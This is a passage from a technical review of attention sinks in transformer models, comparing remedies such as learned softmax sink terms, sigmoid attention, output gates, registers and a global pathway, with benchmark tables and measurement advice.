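Many open-weight models now alternate full attention with sliding-window layers, in which the first token soon falls out of reach. These models can't rely on the StreamingLLM cache rule unless they could also attend to the first tokens in those layers during training. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) and *InfiX-V1* (2026) both describe giving each head a learned sink term instead, following GPT-OSS. InfiX-V1 has three windowed layers for every full-attention layer and uses the learned sink in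 all of them. In the MiMo experiments, the learned sink greatly improved models with sliding windows, which then matched or surpassed models with full attention throughout.

Kimi K3, which has a context of a million tokens, avoids the problem in most of its layers. According to Rizwan and colleagues, 69 of its 93 layers use a form of linear attention and have no cache that grows with the text. The other 24 attend to the whole text and have a gate that can shut off their output. Benchmark scores exist for the full context length, but published measurements of sinks in gated models stop at 128,000 tokens, so it is unclear how well the gates prevent sinks in longer contexts.

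### Storing the cache with fewer bits

Software can also shrink the cache by quantising it, which means storing each number with fewer bits. The rounding errors matter most at the sink. An error $\Delta v$ in a token's value changes the output by the token's attention weight times $\Delta v$, so the same error changes the output 45 times as much when the weight is 0.90 as when it is 0.02. If the sink's value should be zero, rounding can make the head broadcast a small constant instead.

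Errors in the sink's key also affect every other token's weight. In the four-token example, lowering the sink's score by 0.5 reduces its weight from 0.90 to 0.85 and raises the other tokens' total weight by about half, from 0.10 to 0.15.

The usual precaution is to store the first few tokens at full precision. *InnerQ* (2026) keeps a fixed number of initial and recent tokens in 16-bit form and quantises everything in between. It doesn't detect the actual sinks, because that takes extra computation.

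A rule that protects only the first few tokens misses sinks that form later in the text, such as the secondary sinks in Qwen models. *KVSink* (Su and Yuan, 2025) predicts which tokens will be sinks from the extreme activations that develop across the layers, and reports that protecting these tokens works better than protecting the first few, with negligible extra computation. The same weakness affects any cache that permanently keeps only the first four tokens, and the harm could be greater there because a later sink may have collected information from the text before it. Once the cache has dropped that sink, restoring the first token can't bring the information back.

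## Giving the model another way to do what sinks do

Designers of a new model can give it another mechanism to do what sinks do, so that no token has to become a sink. The right mechanism depends on whether the sink keeps a head's output near zero or broadcasts a shared vector. Su and colleagues sort most published remedies into gated attention, modified softmax functions and learnable attention biases. These mainly let heads produce near-zero output.

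### An extra term in the softmax

Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, proposed adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax. With $s_{ij}$ for the score $q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt d$, the weights become

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{1 + \sum_l \exp(s_{il})}$$

With four scores of −10, each weight is now about 0.00005 instead of 0.25, so the head adds almost nothing. The ratios between the weights stay the same. The 1 acts like an extra token whose score and value are both zero. Miller predicted that this would remove the extreme activations that make models hard to compress, but he ran no experiments.

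Newer models let each head learn the size of the extra term. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) gives the formula for a causal model as

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b_h) + \sum_{l \le i} \exp(s_{il})}$$

where $b_h$ is one learned number per head. It starts at zero, which is Miller's version. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned term of this kind in every head but doesn't compare the models with versions that lack it.

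In the earlier four-token example, a learned term with $b_h = 3.81$ could replace the first token. The other tokens would keep their weights of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and the output would be (0.08, 0.08), just as with a sink whose value is zero. Because $b_h$ is the same at every position, it acts as a threshold, and the head's output is close to zero wherever all its scores are well below $b_h$.

The best-controlled evidence comes from the small causal models described earlier, in which each head had an extra learned key with a value of zero. The first-token sinks disappeared and the loss hardly changed. In another run, the extra key's value was also learned, and 72.76% of heads had a sink on that key, compared with 0.04% on the first token. This version is more flexible because the head can use the extra key either to output almost nothing or to add a constant vector, which a term in the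 denominator can't supply.

Learned terms are especially useful in sliding-window layers, which cover only 128 tokens in the gpt-oss models. *InfiX-V1* also attributes more stable training to the learned term. The idea has spread to image models too. *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) includes a learned term in some of the nine vision encoder designs it compares.

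### Sigmoid attention

Sigmoid attention drops the requirement that the weights sum to one. Each weight depends only on its own score:

$$A_{ij} = \sigma(s_{ij}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-s_{ij})}$$

In the same series of small causal models, replacing softmax with unnormalised sigmoid attention lowered the first-token sink rate from 18.18% to 0.44%, and the validation loss fell slightly, from 3.73 to 3.70. Dividing the sigmoid weights by their sum brought the sinks back, at a rate of 30.24%. This is strong evidence that the sinks depend on normalisation rather than on the exponential function. In a model with a billion parameters, sigmoid attention lowered the sink rate from 45.11% to 2.46%, but the loss was slightly worse (3.10 against 3.07). These sink rates were calculated after rescaling the weights to sum to one, since raw sigmoid weights aren't comparable with softmax weights.

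A practical difficulty is that the total weight can grow with the length of the text. A token with a score of zero gets a weight of 0.5, so 1,000 such tokens would have a total weight of 500. Fesser and colleagues describe versions that add a bias, which can depend on the length, to each score before applying the sigmoid. A bias of −6.9 would reduce each of those weights to about 0.001.

### Output gates

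An output gate leaves the softmax unchanged and scales the head's output afterwards:

$$\tilde o_i = o_i \odot \sigma(W_\theta\, \tilde x_i)$$

Here $\tilde x_i$ is the normalised residual vector at position $i$, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. If the gate is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, wherever it attends.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared many kinds of gate in a causal model with 15 billion parameters, 2.54 billion of them active for each token. They trained each version on 400 billion tokens.

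| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| On each entry of the head's output | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| One number per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| Shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 | 60.06 |
| On the value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7% | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| The same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 | 59.02 |
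| Limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 | 60.05 |

The less effective gates reveal the most about what the sink does. A gate that can't go below 0.5 can't silence a head, and it left the sink almost intact. A gate on the values depends on the token that receives attention, so it can't silence a head at one position while leaving it active at another. A gate shared across heads can't silence one head alone. Only gates that could silence a single head at a single position removed most of the sink, as the conditional silence explanation predicts.

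Removing the sink doesn't account for all of the improvement, though. The gate limited to between 0.5 and 1 achieved nearly half of the best reduction in perplexity with the sink still in place. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the non-linear step that a gate adds between the value and output matrices. Extra parameters can't explain the improvement either. Using one gate per head adds only 1.6 million parameters, about 0.01% of the model, and lowered perplexity to 5.792, while adding 201 million parameters' worth of query heads lowered it only to 5.953. Miller had objected to an earlier gate design because it added millions of parameters, but in a model this large the increase is negligible.

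Qiu and colleagues found smaller gains in a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose feed-forward blocks they narrowed to make room for the gate. After 3.5 trillion tokens, perplexity was 6.130 with the gate and 6.180 without it. Gates also made training more stable. At one high learning rate, training diverged without the gate but proceeded normally with it.

Qiu and colleagues then tested long contexts with RULER. They trained models to handle 32,000 tokens, then extended them to 128,000 with YaRN, which stretches the position encoding.

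| Version | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to 32,000, no gate | 88.89 | 79.50 | – | – |
| Trained to 32,000, gate | 90.56 | 79.77 | – | – |
| Extended, no gate | 82.90 | 37.94 | 37.51 | 31.65 |
| Extended, gate | 88.13 | 72.88 | 66.60 | 58.82 |

Sinks apparently did little harm at lengths the model was trained on, since the large difference appeared only after the extension. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a model's sinks adapt poorly when its position encoding changes, but they don't have a rigorous explanation. Extending the model whose gate can't close would be a good test of this, because that model has the gate's other benefits but keeps its sink.

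### Choosing between a gate and a learned sink

A gate can't replace every no-op sink, because the gate depends only on the residual vector at the current position. In the first layer, that vector contains nothing about the previous token, so a gate couldn't control Gemma 7B's apostrophe head. A learned sink term could control it, because the term competes with the previous token's attention score.

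Adding a gate to a model that has already been trained is also riskier than adding a sink. Zhang and colleagues, who gave diffusion language models a permanent sink token, compared it with Qiu and colleagues' gate. They converted two ordinary Qwen2.5 models into diffusion models and trained a third from scratch. These are the average scores over their eight benchmarks:

| Model | Unchanged | Sink token | Gate |
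|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, converted | 40.6 | 45.8 | 42.9 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, converted | 53.9 | 55.4 | 47.2 |
| 0.5 billion parameters, from scratch | 34.4 | 39.9 | 37.7 |

The gate helped both small models but lowered the larger one's average by nearly seven points. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the added parameters made the conversion unstable. Sinks move in diffusion models, so a fixed sink token may help these models more than causal ones.

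Gates are now much more common than learned sinks in new models. *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of model designs, has 31 entries dated between 26 August and 23 November 2026. Sixteen list gated attention, including those for Tencent's Hy4, Kimi K3.1 Pro and an 816-billion-parameter model from Meta. Only one entry, for a coding model from Recursive, lists learned attention sinks. The catalogue probably undercounts learned sinks, because its entries for models based on MiMo-V2.5 don't mention them, although *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes them in an earlier model of that family.

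### Extra tokens for shared information

The older approach adds tokens that give the model a new way to send the same information to every position, which none of these gates does. For example, Memory Transformer put memory tokens in front of a text, and *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* added registers even to models that were already trained.

But heads can still attend to a register, and in DINOv2-G both kinds of sink moved to the registers rather than disappearing.

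Registers can still improve a model. Fesser and colleagues trained ViT-L vision transformers (24 layers with 16 heads each) on ImageNet for 100 epochs, with three runs per design. They used LeJEPA, a training method that needs no labels, and then trained linear probes on the resulting models. In the segmentation tests ADE20K and Pascal VOC, a model must assign a class to every part of an image. Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure the overlap between predicted and true regions.

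| Design | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 69.37% | 0.166 | 0.438 |
| Four registers | 69.31% | 0.187 | 0.499 |
| Output gate | 69.52% | 0.186 | 0.480 |
| Gate and registers | 69.36% | 0.200 | 0.522 |

ImageNet accuracy hardly changed, but gates and registers each improved segmentation, and using both improved it further. This is consistent with gates and registers having partly different functions, though we can't tell from the scores alone what those functions are.

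### A pathway without a position

Fesser and colleagues also designed a global pathway that runs alongside attention and doesn't belong to any token. In each layer, it first computes one weighted average over all positions:

$$\pi_j = \frac{\exp(w_P \cdot \tilde x_j)}{\sum_k \exp(w_P \cdot \tilde x_k)}, \qquad g = \sum_j \pi_j\, W_{V,G}\, \tilde x_j$$

The learned vector $w_P$ determines how much each token contributes to the summary $g$. Each position then receives the summary through its own gate:

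$$\gamma_i = \sigma(w_\gamma \cdot \tilde x_i + b_\gamma), \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i + o_i + \gamma_i\, W_{O,G}\, g$$

Here $o_i$ is the update from ordinary attention. The pathway's update at every position is a multiple of the same vector, so it has rank 1, like the update from a perfect broadcast sink. The pathway collects and sends information in a single layer, whereas a broadcast sink needs one layer for each step. Because $g$ has no position, no head can attend to it.

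A model won't necessarily use the new route. On the artificial broadcast task, adding the pathway alone changed little, and the most-attended token in the second layer still received 91% of the attention. Fesser and colleagues therefore added a penalty for sending shared updates through attention. For each penalised layer $\ell$, they computed the ratio

$$r_\ell = \frac{\lVert \bar O^{\ell} \rVert_F^2}{\lVert O^{\ell} \rVert_F^2}$$

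where $O^\ell$ is the layer's whole attention update and $\bar O^\ell$ replaces each of its rows with their average. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The training loss then includes the average of these ratios over the penalised layers, multiplied by a constant that sets the strength of the penalty. The ratio is close to 1 if attention adds the same vector everywhere and 0 if its updates average to zero. In the four-token example with the large sink value, it is above 0.999.

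The denominator has to change along with the numerator during training. When Fesser and colleagues treated it as a constant, the model could reduce the penalty by shrinking all its attention updates. In one attempt, ImageNet accuracy fell from 66% to between 0.2% and 2.4% within an epoch.

With the working penalty, the highest share of attention on any one token in the broadcast task fell to 6% in both layers, and the task error was about the same (0.144 against 0.140). Replacing $g$ with the summary from another input transferred most of that input's message (cosine similarity 0.89). In a simpler version without the gates $\gamma_i$, moving the message to the pathway raised the error from 0.309 to 0.365.

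### The experiment in a vision transformer

To test the pathway on real images, Fesser and colleagues trained four ViT-L models with LeJEPA for 50 epochs. They counted sinks in 1,984 images, using the 90%-of-positions rule described earlier. The first three numeric columns give the average number of sinks per image, across 368 heads.

| Design | No-op-like | Broadcast-like | All sinks | ImageNet | ADE20K | Pascal VOC |
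|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 60.2% | 0.212 | 0.601 |
| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 3.88 | 61.0% | 0.216 | 0.595 |
| Pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 54.9% | 0.181 | 0.527 |
| Gate, pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 60.6% | 0.217 | 0.610 |

The gate eliminated the no-op-like sinks but produced about 40 times as many broadcast-like ones. Adding the penalised pathway then reduced the broadcast-like sinks by 86%. Fesser and colleagues conclude that giving the model an explicit no-op shifts shared computation towards broadcast sinks, and that the pathway takes over much of that computation.

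The increase in broadcast-like sinks doesn't depend on the counting rule. When Fesser and colleagues required every position to give the sink at least 90% of its attention, the gated model still had 1.05 broadcast-like sinks per image and the ordinary model had none. The loss of no-op-like sinks is less certain, because the ordinary model had at most 0.02 per image under any of the strict rules. Even 3.80 sinks per image is only about 1% of the heads.

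The increase could also come from how sinks are counted. The count classifies them by value norm, which the gate doesn't change. A head that can close its gate no longer needs a sink with a short value vector to add nothing. It could give all its attention to an ordinary token and close its gate, and the rule would still count that token as broadcast-like. The drop after adding the pathway doesn't settle this, because the penalty applies to the attention update before the gate and so discourages such sinks even if they do nothing. Measuring the head's output after the gate, or zeroing the sink's value in the gated model, would show how many of the 3.80 actually broadcast.

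The probe scores also call for some caution, because Fesser and colleagues trained each of these four models only once. The two models with the pathway also started with a much larger multiplier on each block's output (1 instead of 0.0001), so the pathway wasn't the only difference. The combined design beat the gate alone by only 0.001 on ADE20K, and it took 51 minutes per epoch, compared with 33 for ordinary attention. The low scores for the model with the pathway and penalty but no gate are more convincing, because they are well below the other three models' scores on all three tests.

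### Measuring more than the number of sinks

In this experiment, the model with the fewest sinks had the worst scores. The gated model had nearly nine times as many sinks as the ordinary one but did better on two of the three tests. A drop in the number of sinks could mean that the model has a better way to do what sinks do, or that it has stopped doing it.

The count can also change by chance. Rizwan and colleagues trained a very small causal language model three times with the same architecture, data and schedule. The first token received 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5% of the attention in the three runs. With only one run of each design, a researcher could easily mistake such variation for an effect of the design, so judging a remedy by its sinks takes several runs.

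It helps to measure separately whether heads can still be silent and whether they still share information. To test for silence, you can measure the length of each head's final output, after any gate, and check how much it varies between positions. To test for shared information, you can measure what fraction of the update is common to all positions, then replace the sink's value or the pathway's summary with one from another input. The comparison should also cover the model's performance, including on texts longer than those it was trained on.

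The trade between no-op and broadcast sinks was observed in a bidirectional vision model and may not occur in causal language models. Qiu and colleagues measured attention to the first token, which can't broadcast anything specific to the text, but sinks can also form at other tokens. In the last layer of their gated model, attention became more concentrated on individual tokens. Those tokens could be broadcast sinks, or the heads could be looking up particular words. Since Qiu and colleagues released their models, one could count sinks at every position with and without the gate and test what information any new ones send.

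The global pathway would need changes to work in a causal model. Its summary includes every token, so during training it would reveal the tokens the model has to predict. Each position could instead receive a summary of only the text up to that point, but the summaries would then differ between positions, and the combined update would no longer have rank 1.
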